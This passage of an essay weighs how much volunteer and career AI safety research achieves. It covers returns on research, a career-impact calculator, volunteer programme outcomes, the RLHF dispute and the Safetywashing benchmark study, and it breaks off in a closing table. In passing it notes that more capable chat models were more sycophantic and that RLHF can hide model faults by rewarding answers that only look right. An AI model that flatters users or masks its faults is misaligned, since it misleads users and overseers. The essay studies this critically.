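Logarithmic returns follow from knowing little about the problem, so if we know something solid about it, returns may not be logarithmic. For example, if every safe system needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing on top of some discovery of unknown difficulty, the first few hundred researcher-years can't solve the problem, however lucky the researchers are. Or if a slow method would certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years, the last stretch before 100,000 is worth much more than a 1/x curve implies, because it brings near-certain success.

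*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes that the logarithm also depends on the problem's importance and tractability staying the same as people put in more resources, but these may change. Some experiments need a team with a large computer, so ten people might fail working separately but succeed together. Up to that team size, returns increase rather than diminish. Alignment could also depend on a single discovery worth more than all the others combined, in which case progress would come in one jump rather than gradually.

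Finally, alignment might not be solvable before superintelligence arrives, or at all, which can make p arbitrarily small. Cotton-Barratt argues that the remaining uncertainty about difficulty matters less than people expect, because it enters through a logarithm. Needing a million times today's work instead of a thousand times only halves the value of an hour. But the argument holds only if a fairly quick solution is plausible. Someone confident that alignment will take generations should put the value of an hour before 2030 near zero.

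### Helping other people work

A volunteer can reduce the remaining work by more than the hours they put in if they save other researchers time. If the volunteer spends those 60 productive hours on a tool that saves 100 researchers five hours each, the field gains 500 hours, and S comes two hours earlier instead of 14 minutes. If only three people use the tool, it saves 15 hours, and the volunteer would have done better to spend the 60 hours directly on the remaining work.

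Some contributions make the field grow, for example by bringing in people who later bring in others. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* models the extreme case, in which all growth comes from work already done. Raising the total work done so far by 1% then raises the total at every later date by 1%. The value of an hour is proportional to 1/h, where h is the work done so far, instead of 1/x.

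Steady growth of 21% a year up to 1,100 people would imply that the field has done roughly 6,300 researcher-years of work so far. An hour that contributes to the field's growth is then worth 2.4 times as much as an hour of direct research if the final total is 15,000 researcher-years, and 24 times as much if it is 150,000. The multiple rises because making the field 1% larger adds more research when the field will become larger. Cotton-Barratt thinks this model is probably unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between it and the case where nobody else responds. In alignment, much of the growth surely comes from outside the field, as when a company hires safety staff after an incident.

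How other people respond to a contribution can also reduce its value. If volunteers make good progress on a topic, a funder may decide that the topic no longer needs money and spend it elsewhere. The topic loses that funding, but alignment as a whole may not be worse off.

A few contributions change what the field works on. Suppose a volunteer's result leads 1% of the field, 11 people, to spend a year on something twice as useful as what they would otherwise have done. The gain is 11 researcher-years, or 22,000 hours. Even a 1 in 370 chance of this is worth as much on average as 60 ordinary hours, and a 1 in 37 chance is worth ten times as much. Steering those 11 people towards something useless would lose just as much. Nobody has good figures for these chances. Most research output also comes from a minority of researchers, so an average is a poor guide to what any one volunteer will contribute.

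*How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduces an online tool that Cotton-Barratt helped design, and acknowledges that the tool leaves out both serial work and the influence of early research on a field's direction. The tool calculates one person's share of the reduction in risk from the total risk, the fraction of it that doubling the research community would remove, and the community's eventual size. A commenter objected that early work is probably worth the most per person. The reply was that this is a real gap but probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten.

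### A calculator for a whole career

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, built a fuller calculator in 2026 to help him choose a career. The AI model Claude did much of the calculation and literature search. Hazem wanted a low estimate that would convince people who doubt the importance of AI risk. He found one earlier attempt, Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022), which is more optimistic because it counts many more future people.

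Hazem considers a graduate who starts in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before general AI arrives. The graduate is 30% as productive as an average researcher for the first two years and 70% as productive after that, and so contributes 1.7 average researcher-years to a field total of about 15,000. Hazem puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.75% and assumes that each doubling of the field's total effort cuts that risk by a relative 5%. Hazem also assumes that 30% of the graduate's work would not otherwise have been done.

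These inputs are enough to work out the answer by hand:

- 1.7 researcher-years added to 15,000 is 0.00016 of a doubling.
- At 5% per doubling, this cuts the risk by 8.2 parts in a million of its size.
- The risk is 0.75%, so the absolute cut is 6.1 in 100 million.
- The 30% that is additional comes to 1.8 in 100 million.

That is a very small probability for a career, but *How much does work in AI safety help the world* suggests looking elsewhere only if the chance is much lower than 1 in 10 billion, which is roughly one person's equal share of influence over the future. The chance for Hazem's graduate is about 180 times that figure.

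To turn the probability into money, Hazem assumes that about 90 billion people are at stake, including future generations, and that saving a life costs $4,000 through the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Multiplying the probability by the number of people gives about 1,660 lives, or $6.6 million at $4,000 each. Hazem's published total is $13.6 million, about twice as much. Using $5,400 a life, his own adjusted cost for a world in which AI may soon change everything, gives $8.9 million, still well short of his total. He also cuts the yearly value from $5.1 million to $2.5 million by lowering the risk to 0.38%, and then to $1 million by lowering the 5% to 3%, but that last step should leave $1.5 million.

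The inputs are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Hazem attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but one of its members then pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Using that figure would make the graduate's contribution 33 times larger, about 6 in 10 million. Hazem added a correction in May 2026 but left the calculation unchanged, and he now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The other estimates he cites range from 0.38%, which is the superforecasters' estimate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of the chance of extinction by 2100, to about 9%, the mean in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

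The figure of 5% per doubling has even less support. It comes from a comment under Taylor's post that suggested 5–10%, and Hazem says nobody has measured it. It matches Cotton-Barratt's figure of even odds within a thousand times today's work, but that was also only an illustration. A better number would be hard to get by experiment, because there have been no catastrophes to count and we can't observe the same world with half as many alignment researchers.

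### Why 200 hours seem to beat a career

The fixed-stock calculation gave a figure of 2 in a million for a part-time volunteer. Hazem's inputs give about 2 in 100 million for a full-time researcher working for 3.6 years. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the volunteer achieves about 100 times as much as the researcher, which is absurd.

The table starts from the fixed-stock calculation and changes one assumption at a time until it reaches Hazem's. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

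| Assumption | Gain from one average researcher-year | Gain from the volunteer's 60 productive hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock, bell curve for the finishing date | 67,000 in a billion | 2,000 in a billion |
| 5% per doubling, total of 15,000 researcher-years | 4,800 in a billion | 140 in a billion |
| Catastrophe has a probability of only 0.75% | 36 in a billion | 1.1 in a billion |
| Only 30% of the work is additional | 11 in a billion | 0.3 in a billion |

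The largest drop, by a factor of 133, comes from including the risk of catastrophe. The fixed-stock calculation gives the chance that safety research is ready in time, but doesn't cover what happens if it isn't. Hazem's calculator gives the chance of preventing a catastrophe, and with that risk set at 0.75%, AI would almost certainly turn out fine without any help. Two people who agree on how useful a volunteer's work is can therefore reach estimates a hundredfold apart if they disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

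The estimate drops by a factor of 14 because the two calculations assume different amounts of knowledge about the remaining work. The bell curve assumes the work will be finished within a few years of the date when superintelligence becomes possible, so a year's work by the field at that point has about a 7% chance of completing the job. At 5% per doubling, the same 1,100 researcher-years add only 0.5%. The bell curve was an illustration, and real knowledge of alignment's difficulty is probably closer to the ignorance that the smaller figure assumes.

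The last factor, 3.3, doesn't really apply to volunteers, since they seldom take a place from anyone. Without it, the chance that 200 hours of work makes the difference is 1.1 in a billion with Hazem's sceptical risk, or 36 in a billion with Samotsvety's 25%. Multiplied by the eight billion people now alive, that is an average of about nine or 290 lives saved. Nearly all of that average comes from the tiny chance of making the difference for everyone, and both estimates depend on the 5% figure, which hasn't been measured. If the true figure is 0.05%, which nobody can rule out, the lower estimate falls from nine lives to less than a tenth of a life.

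## What volunteer research has produced and what it costs others

The figure of 60 productive hours out of a volunteer's 200 was an assumption. Programmes that train and organise volunteers keep records that might help test it, but these are mostly counts of people and papers, and neither is a good measure of how much of the remaining work got done.

### People who found jobs

AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, is one of the older programmes. Participants join a small online team, usually alongside a job or degree, and spend about three months on a project that someone else proposed and leads. The first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams. For the ninth, in 2024, the camp had some money for participants' stipends but none for salaries, so its two organisers worked unpaid.

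The organisers of AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research to survey and interview former participants. The camp reported, as a preliminary result, that it produces one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000–30,000 of funding. One alumnus described the assessment as mostly asking people what they had thought of the camp and what they were doing now. For a later report, an organiser asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them. Any estimate of what would have happened without the camp would then come largely from the alumni.

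Arb's price per new researcher looks plausible. The camp budgeted $313,000 for a normal edition of about 160 people. At Arb's price, that would produce 10 to 26 new researchers, or 6–16% of participants. According to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, an events listing, alumni have found 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. The number of jobs equals 17% of the number of participants in the first eight editions, or a smaller share if it includes jobs found by alumni of later editions.

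But the price doesn't include unpaid time. The 2026 camp asked for 10 hours a week. If the 130 people in the ninth edition worked that much for 13 weeks, they put in about 17,000 hours, or between 800 and 2,000 for each new researcher. Those hours also went into research projects, so they weren't spent only on producing new researchers.

SPAR is larger and growing quickly. SPAR's *Mentor*, a notice from 2025, calls it a volunteer programme in which mentees give 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. Kairos (2026), the organisation that runs it, has paid staff and recently raised $50 million for all its work over two years. Kairos also supports university groups and runs short workshops, and it identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants who now work in the field, and staff then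 checked each one. Kairos calls the figure conservative, but it doesn't say how many people took part, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Kairos also believes that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to have an impact, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. It has noticed many of them dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on safety. The shorter time may partly reflect these faster career changes, which needn't mean that research is finished or used any sooner.

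Apart Research starts with weekend hackathons, whose participants are unpaid but may win a prize. It invites the best teams to develop their ideas over some weeks, then supports a few of them as fellows for four to six months. By November 2025 more than 5,000 people had taken part in its 45 hackathons, and Apart knew of 30 who had found places at other organisations, or about one in 170. Apart designed the programme to drop most people early. The true number of career changes is probably higher than 30, because Apart had kept only limited records on those who attended at local sites.

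### From a weekend's work to a paper

Apart's hackathons had produced 485 reports by then, and its 105 fellows had published 22 peer-reviewed papers. Beginners can produce a report. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes one local event where 33 people turned up on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report, though most had never done any AI safety research. Turning a report into a published paper takes months more and a lot of paid help.

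That help is the main expense. In its 2025 appeal for funds, Apart Research said that $100,000 would pay for four papers, or $25,000 each. Its full budget for a year was $954,800, of which 73% was for staff, and it aimed to publish 10 to 15 papers. Dividing the full budget by that number of papers gives $64,000 to $95,000 each, but the budget also covered training and events, so the cost of a paper is probably between the two estimates.

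EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online community of volunteers, achieved something similar in 2025 with its Summer of Open AI Research, which had no budget. More than 500 people applied to work on 12 projects, and the organisers accepted 142. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 people were still active at the end, and conference workshops accepted at least four papers from the programme.

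This is impressive for a programme with no money. Some of its projects were about AI safety, but three of the four papers have little to do with alignment. They cover continuing piano pieces, compressing audio, and the poor spatial reasoning of models that process images. The fourth describes a way to reduce a language model's hallucinations, which at least concerns whether a model does what its users want. Someone who volunteers for "open AI research" to make superintelligence safer should check what the project is about.

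A count of papers can also miss most of what a programme achieves. When AI Safety Camp appealed for funds, a critic noted that only two papers on its list dated from 2022 or later, although its latest camp had 52 participants. Neither paper had appeared at a top conference. An alumnus replied that the whole list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen since the years when everybody agreed the camp was good. An organiser added that the list covered only work done at the camp, and that most of the camp's value came from what people learned there and did later.

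That defence is reasonable, but it makes the camp's value harder to check. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, looked at the proposed projects instead. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps but unexcited about almost all the new research directions and the people leading them, and he recommended against funding. His judgement could also be wrong, but the disagreement shows that a programme's alumni, who may have joined five years ago, are limited evidence about what a new volunteer will get from it.

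### Most of the output comes from a few people

Research output is very unequal even among professionals. In data from the Norwegian researcher Svein Kyvik, about 20% of academics produced half the output, averaging four times as much per person as the rest.

If volunteers followed the same pattern, and the average volunteer did the equivalent of 60 hours of research in a year, the top fifth would each do the equivalent of 150 hours and the rest about 38. Volunteers' output is probably more unequal than this, because academics have passed many rounds of selection and their employers pay them to continue, while a volunteer who gets bored can stop. The value of people's papers is also likely to vary more than the number they write.

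Kairos plans on this assumption. When it estimates how soon people have an impact, it looks at perhaps the top 10% of SPAR's participants. The camp's critic similarly argued that counting new researchers, as Arb's assessment did, treats them as equal when one may produce more than the other twenty combined. If so, a single person could justify a programme's whole cost. The programme would also be very hard to evaluate, because a cohort without such a person might just have been unlucky.

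The average is still the right estimate of expected value for someone who is deciding whether to volunteer and has no idea how they compare with other volunteers. A few months of work should give them some idea.

### Tools that need someone to look after them

Volunteers also build things that other people can use for years, if somebody maintains them. One example is AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about the risks of AI. Volunteers developed the site, according to AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, and they help with the writing and editing. Some of the writers had funding. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* lists grants of about $46,000 and $54,000 for writing fellowships.

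The project has struggled for money. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the AISafety.info team put its normal costs at $12,000 a month and said it was operating with a skeleton crew for half that. It had raised $395 towards a goal of $40,000. It is unclear how much good the site does. When the project sought a grant, a commenter asked for visitor numbers. Those would help, but even high numbers wouldn't show how many readers would have learned the same things elsewhere.

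A similarly named website, AISafety.com, is a directory of resources for the field. It has 1.25 paid staff and many volunteers, according to its *About us* page, and costs about $100,000 a year to run. In March 2026 its list of *Volunteer projects* (2026) had 38 entries, of which 18 were active, 16 needed an owner, and four were paused. One paused project was TRecursive, an interactive map of AI safety research whose founder had run out of time and wanted somebody else to continue it.

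So there are plenty of ideas for volunteer projects, and plenty of half-built websites. The list includes a directory of research teams, a proposed information hub and two feeds of AI safety content. Taking over a working project that others use may therefore do more good than starting another. For instance, the Alignment Research Dataset, a regularly updated collection of texts about alignment from the field's main sources, needed a new maintainer in March 2026. Members of AI Alignment McGill had used it to build AlignmentSearch, a chatbot that answers questions from those texts, and the volunteers behind AISafety.info then built their own chatbot on top of AlignmentSearch.

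### Who used the results

A contribution usually has to reach someone who builds, tests or regulates AI before it can make superintelligence safer. Most documented contributions stop one or two steps before reaching such a person.

One of the longest-lasting projects began at AI Safety Camp in the spring of 2022, where a participant new to the field worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. His team later won a grant of about $125,000 to continue. Two years after the camp, he wrote that the research was "basically still continuing" at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation where he then worked. Six camp alumni, including both of Apollo's co-founders, worked there. He believes he might never have entered the field without the camp, and he donated €5,000 to it. In his account, he doesn't mention any AI company that changed its models because of the research.

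Apart's best-known paper introduced DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots. It earned a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference where most accepted papers get only a poster. It also led the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules for general-purpose AI, to ask Apart's chief executive at the time for technical advice on tests for manipulation. This is real influence on a regulator, although the advice is not yet a rule that companies must follow.

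In another project, an Apart team criticised the cybersecurity tests that Meta used for its Llama models and presented the criticism directly to Meta's staff at a conference. Apart reports that the work led to an invitation for its staff to speak at an EU AI Office workshop, but doesn't report that Meta changed the tests.

METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, made more direct use of Apart's participants. It needed many tasks for its tests, and Apart organised people to create hundreds. METR also hired one participant from a hackathon the two organisations held in March 2024. METR knew what it wanted before anybody started. When a volunteer writes a paper first and then looks for a reader, the paper has to be published, noticed and believed, and it may fail at any of those steps.

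A much clearer case of a company using volunteers' work involves EleutherAI. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest open-source language model, and by March 2023 the company Together had built a chatbot on it. The chatbot was also released as open source, but it wasn't a safety measure. Safety researchers can study open models, which one of EleutherAI's founders gave as a reason to release them, but open models may also speed up AI progress.

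These histories come mainly from people who have reason to present them favorably, yet they contain no example of a company that changed how it trains or tests a model because of volunteer work. Such examples may exist, since companies rarely explain where every idea came from, and an idea that has passed through several people may reach a company without the volunteer's name on it.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

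Luke Marks, a former Apart fellow who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that the programme gave him "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". He may be right, but he can't observe the career he would have had without it. Someone able enough to get a place at Anthropic might have found another way in within a few months, or he might have given up, in which case the estimate is too low.

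Surveys add another problem, because people who are doing well are more likely to answer. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. According to an analysis of the survey, respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. For example, if 40 of a programme's 100 alumni work in AI safety, and 60% of them reply but only 20% of the others do, the survey gets 36 replies, 24 of them from people in the field. The programme's success rate then appears to be 67% when it is actually 40%.

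Kairos avoids this problem by searching for its former participants instead of waiting for them to write in. It also has a stronger claim than most to some credit, since many of those 80 people had no other contact with AI safety programmes and answered surveys before and after taking part. But interest in the field was rising anyway. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants cited recent events such as the Hugging Face attack. Someone who applied because of the news would probably have looked for another way to help if SPAR had turned them down.

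A better method is to compare people a programme only just accepted with people it only just rejected. Suppose that two years later 20% of the first group and 12% of the second work in AI safety. If the two groups were equally able and keen at the start, the programme raised the chance by about eight percentage points. The programme's own records, which cover only the people it accepted, would have shown 20%, more than twice its real effect.

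SPAR would be a good place to try this. It tells unsuccessful applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places and that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small. There is no single pass mark because each mentor chooses separately and looks for particular skills, but mentors could name the candidates they find hard to separate and draw lots between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 12%, SPAR would need about 330 people in each group. It expects to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, so it could probably collect enough borderline cases in a few rounds. A programme the size of AI Safety Camp would need many years.

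Even this comparison could mislead, because if there are only a few jobs, an accepted applicant may take one that a rejected applicant would have had. The programme then seems to have created a researcher when it has only changed who got hired. And since no sensible programme would reject outstanding applicants at random, the method measures the effect only on borderline ones. It can't show what a programme does for the outstanding applicants, who may account for most of its value.

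### Other people's time

Volunteers are unpaid, but they can take time from better researchers. SPAR's mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 309 mentees on 80 projects, or nearly four per project.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the mentees get done. Hazem puts a beginner's productivity at 0.3 times that of an average researcher. Assuming one mentor per project, if the mentor gives 2 hours a week and each mentee gives 5, the mentees together do the equivalent of 5.8 hours of an average researcher's work, or 2.9 hours for each hour of the mentor's time. If the mentor gives 10 hours and each mentee gives 20, this ratio is 2.3. In both cases, the field gains immediately unless the mentor is more than two or three times as productive as an average researcher. But if the mentor gives 10 hours and each mentee only 5, the ratio falls to about 0.6, and even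 a mentor of average productivity would get more done working alone.

Most mentors probably aren't so productive that mentoring volunteers is a bad use of their time. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has been through MATS. AI Safety Camp goes further and accepts unknown project leads, who get help with their own projects in return. An organiser argues that this lets the camp grow without competing for the few well-known mentors. But its participants get less guidance from experts, and one told the organisers that he or she would have learned more by doing something else.

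People who aren't researchers can do some of the supervision. MATS employs research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and make progress on them. In its survey of mentors from the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of the research managers and valued their help at $3,000. Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR, which will use more of its budget and less of mentors' time.

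Applications also take up the time of reviewers and of people who are turned down. At ten minutes each, reading SPAR's 6,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, or half a working year. If each application takes two hours to write, the roughly 5,500 unsuccessful ones add up to 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. AI Safety Camp found that assessing applications took more time than anything else in running the programme, and that its reviewers often couldn't tell which applicants suited which project. It now leaves the interviews to the project leads, who know what they need.

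Language models probably make this worse. Kairos reports that many more of its applications now seem low-quality, though the number of good ones has also risen. It doesn't say how many were machine-written. A model can produce a plausible application, bug report or research paper in minutes, but a person may still need an hour to find out that it is wrong. If each submission takes an hour to check, a reviewer spends three hours per useful submission when one in three is useful, and twenty hours when the share falls to one in twenty. The reviewer may then stop reading submissions from strangers, which hurts careful volunteers as well as careless ones.

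A volunteer can save reviewers time by doing most of the checking in advance. If the volunteer provides code that runs on the first attempt, the raw data, and a short explanation of what would prove the result wrong, a review might take 20 minutes instead of an afternoon.

### Research without a frontier model

Outsiders can't do some kinds of alignment research. In 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. When it explained the grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that companies like itself are in a unique position to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing. That includes methods that must be built into a model during its development. An outsider can't test a model that only the company can access, or rerun its training with one thing changed.

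But OpenAI also wrote that in many kinds of useful research "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". The fund covers subjects such as computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, many of which can be studied with little or no access to a large model. OpenAI particularly wants work that would still matter if today's methods stop scaling. Its own staff have most reason to improve the methods the company already uses, so an outsider who assumes those methods will fail is less likely to duplicate their work.

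OpenAI has an interest in being seen to support outside research, and its statement isn't evidence that it will use the results. Independent research also differs from volunteer research. The fund usually gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million, and OpenAI's money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. A student with free evenings might work with a funded team but is unlikely to win such a grant alone.

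Experiments are still possible on a smaller budget. Apart has offered hackathon teams $400 of free computing each, and its fellows more than $5,000. Ellen's 2026 appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Though too small to train a frontier model, sums like these can pay for many runs of an existing one or for further training of a small one, enough to look for failures such as subliminal learning.

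A result from a small model may not hold for a large one. A volunteer who finds a new failure in an open model, or a way to fix one, therefore needs someone at a company to repeat the experiment on a larger model that the volunteer can't use. That person has to find the result, trust it enough to try it, and have a few days to spare.

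## When alignment work has no effect or does harm

Even if a company finds and uses a volunteer's result, the world may be no safer, or less safe. If developers don't wait for safety research, the outcome depends on the gap between S, the date when safety research is ready, and C, the date when someone can build superintelligence. A result that brings both dates a week closer leaves the gap unchanged. If it brings S one week closer and C two weeks closer, the volunteer has made things worse.

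### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chat models on people's ratings. A second model, called the reward model, learns from the ratings to predict which answers people would prefer. The chat model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

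Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One of them, Paul Christiano, worked on it at OpenAI and saw it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't judge directly. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By January 2023 the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and Oliver Habryka challenged him in the comments. Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft. He put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

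Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues, without RLHF. He credited its success mainly to an easy interface and to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI trained one of its models by imitation and that model's successor with RLHF, and Christiano judged the improvement real but modest. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the training data.

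Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which apparently hadn't had RLHF and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't. None of this evidence isolates the effect of RLHF.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the size of the effect than their argument suggests. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion in extra investment was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought artificial general intelligence one to four weeks closer. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards that goal than most AI investment does. In the bell-curve example where developers don't wait, moving C that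 much earlier lowers the chance of safety by 0.1–0.6 percentage points on Christiano's guess and by 1.1–2.2 on Habryka's. Both guesses are for the whole release, and RLHF was only part of it.

By this measure, RLHF was worthwhile only if it brought S forward by more than it brought C forward. Christiano argued that researchers need to build simple methods before they can test better ones, and that they learn most from systems close to the dangerous kind. If he was right, getting such systems earlier also brings S closer. But he conceded that some of the better methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could perhaps have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else.

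### What people have said since

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, broadens the criticism. He argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all helped to scale up language models and then added RLHF, while telling themselves that this made AI safer. He cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That suggests a large commercial benefit, though the smaller model had been trained to please those same raters. Ngo also says that RLHF has hardly led to the better methods it was supposed to produce.

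Ngo is particularly critical of the "overhang" argument. Christiano had written that avoiding RLHF would slow progress for a while but make it faster and more abrupt later, when people realised what they had been missing. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used the same reasoning to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. If they speed up everything that might limit progress, he argues, nothing will be left to slow it down later.

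In a reply under the essay, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, accepts that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect but defends building RLHF first. For example, researchers testing "debate", in which AI systems argue and a person judges, need a simpler method to compare it with. Otherwise they can't tell whether an improvement came from the debate or just from the human ratings. The team's head also notes that AI could be in a worse state, since today's models mostly don't do the damage they could and write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor.

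The Anthropic researcher would consider changing careers if past alignment work had made things worse overall, but wants its benefits counted as carefully as its harms. Ngo answered that this would require judging what would have happened otherwise, which he doesn't think anyone can do reliably. This difficulty also limits his own case, and he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His main complaint, he says, is about researchers who deceived themselves. The dispute gives good reason to think that alignment work can speed up AI, but no reliable estimate of whether RLHF did more harm than good.

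### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Other alignment work may have no lasting effect because larger models would have solved the problem anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety benchmarks measure such problems.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined these into one score per model, using the weighted combination that varied most across the models (the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variation). They then ranked the models by this combined score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant safer behaviour.

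For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with ability tests measures much the same thing they do. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
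| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

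Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with general ability.

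These figures describe models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. Ren and colleagues advise checking the correlations again whenever training methods change. But the results still suggest which problems deserve a volunteer's time. More capable models were better at avoiding misconceptions without special effort, but they were also more sycophantic, so sycophancy was more likely to need separate work.

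A low correlation with ability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too. A high correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular method does to a single model. For instance, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, because it rewards accuracy as well as honest confidence. It can still fairly compare two ways of improving the same model's confidence. A volunteer with a possible fix can test one model with and without it, on both safety and ability. If only the safety score rises, the fix probably isn't just making the model more capable.

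If both rise, the fix may still be worthwhile. The Anthropic researcher pointed out in reply to Ngo that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, so correcting them will nearly always make the products more valuable.

### False reassurance

Even research that reduces the risk of catastrophe can do harm if it persuades a developer to launch. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that developers will accept more risk than they should, because they don't fully count what everyone else would lose. Suppose a company will launch only if it thinks the risk is below 20%, while the public would be better off waiting until it is below 5%. If research cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, the company launches, and the world faces a 15% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while.

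If the company would have launched at a 25% risk anyway, the same research cuts that risk by ten percentage points. Developers have so far paused for days or weeks, which suggests they would rarely delay a launch for long. The harm described in *When is AI safety research harmful* is therefore probably less common than the benefit.

Research does harm if it lowers a company's estimate of the risk without lowering the risk itself. A model that misbehaves 6% of the time will pass 50 independent tests about one time in 20. If a volunteer reports the 50 passes as proof of safety, a developer who believes it may launch a model it would have held back after another hundred tests. RLHF carries a similar danger, since it can hide a model's faults by rewarding answers that only look right. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that companies would have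 hidden the obvious faults by cruder means anyway.

Good safety methods might also slow down only the companies that use them. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that, without regulation, cautious companies will adopt such methods and fall behind reckless ones that ignore them. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, finds this less convincing now that Anthropic has taken the lead. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that don't slow a company down.

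### People who could have done something better

If a volunteer spends 60 productive hours on a useless topic, the loss is whatever else they would have achieved in that time, plus any time mentors and reviewers put in. The loss grows if other people take up the same topic.

One commenter on Ngo's essay thinks many junior researchers partly wasted their time on AI control because they took up the topic without understanding why Redwood Research worked on it. Redwood's reasons depended on its own position and on the state of the field. The commenter suggests that the researchers should have spent six weeks reading Redwood's posts before starting any experiments.

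The label "safety research" can also be misleading. Ren and colleagues note that people tend to count work by famous safety researchers as safety research, whatever its topic, and that researchers have an incentive to describe work on general ability as safety work when they apply for grants. A grant won this way pays for work that makes AI more capable, and a safety project may go unfunded.

### The break-even point

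The estimates so far have assumed that a contribution either helps or does nothing, an omission that a reader also pointed out in Hazem's calculator. Suppose instead that it helps with probability p, by an amount g, and otherwise does harm h. It is worth doing only if

p × g > (1 − p) × h

which is the same as p > h/(g + h). If the harm would be twice as large as the help, p must be more than two thirds. At 70% the expected gain is 0.7g − 0.3 × 2g, or only 0.1g. The volunteer means well and will probably help, but nine tenths of the apparent value has gone. A contribution that would add 2 in a million to the chance of safety if it helped now adds an average of 0.2 in a million.

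The table gives the expected gain as a share of g.

| Chance that the work helps | Harm as large as the help | Harm twice as large | Harm three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | −0.47 | −0.96 |
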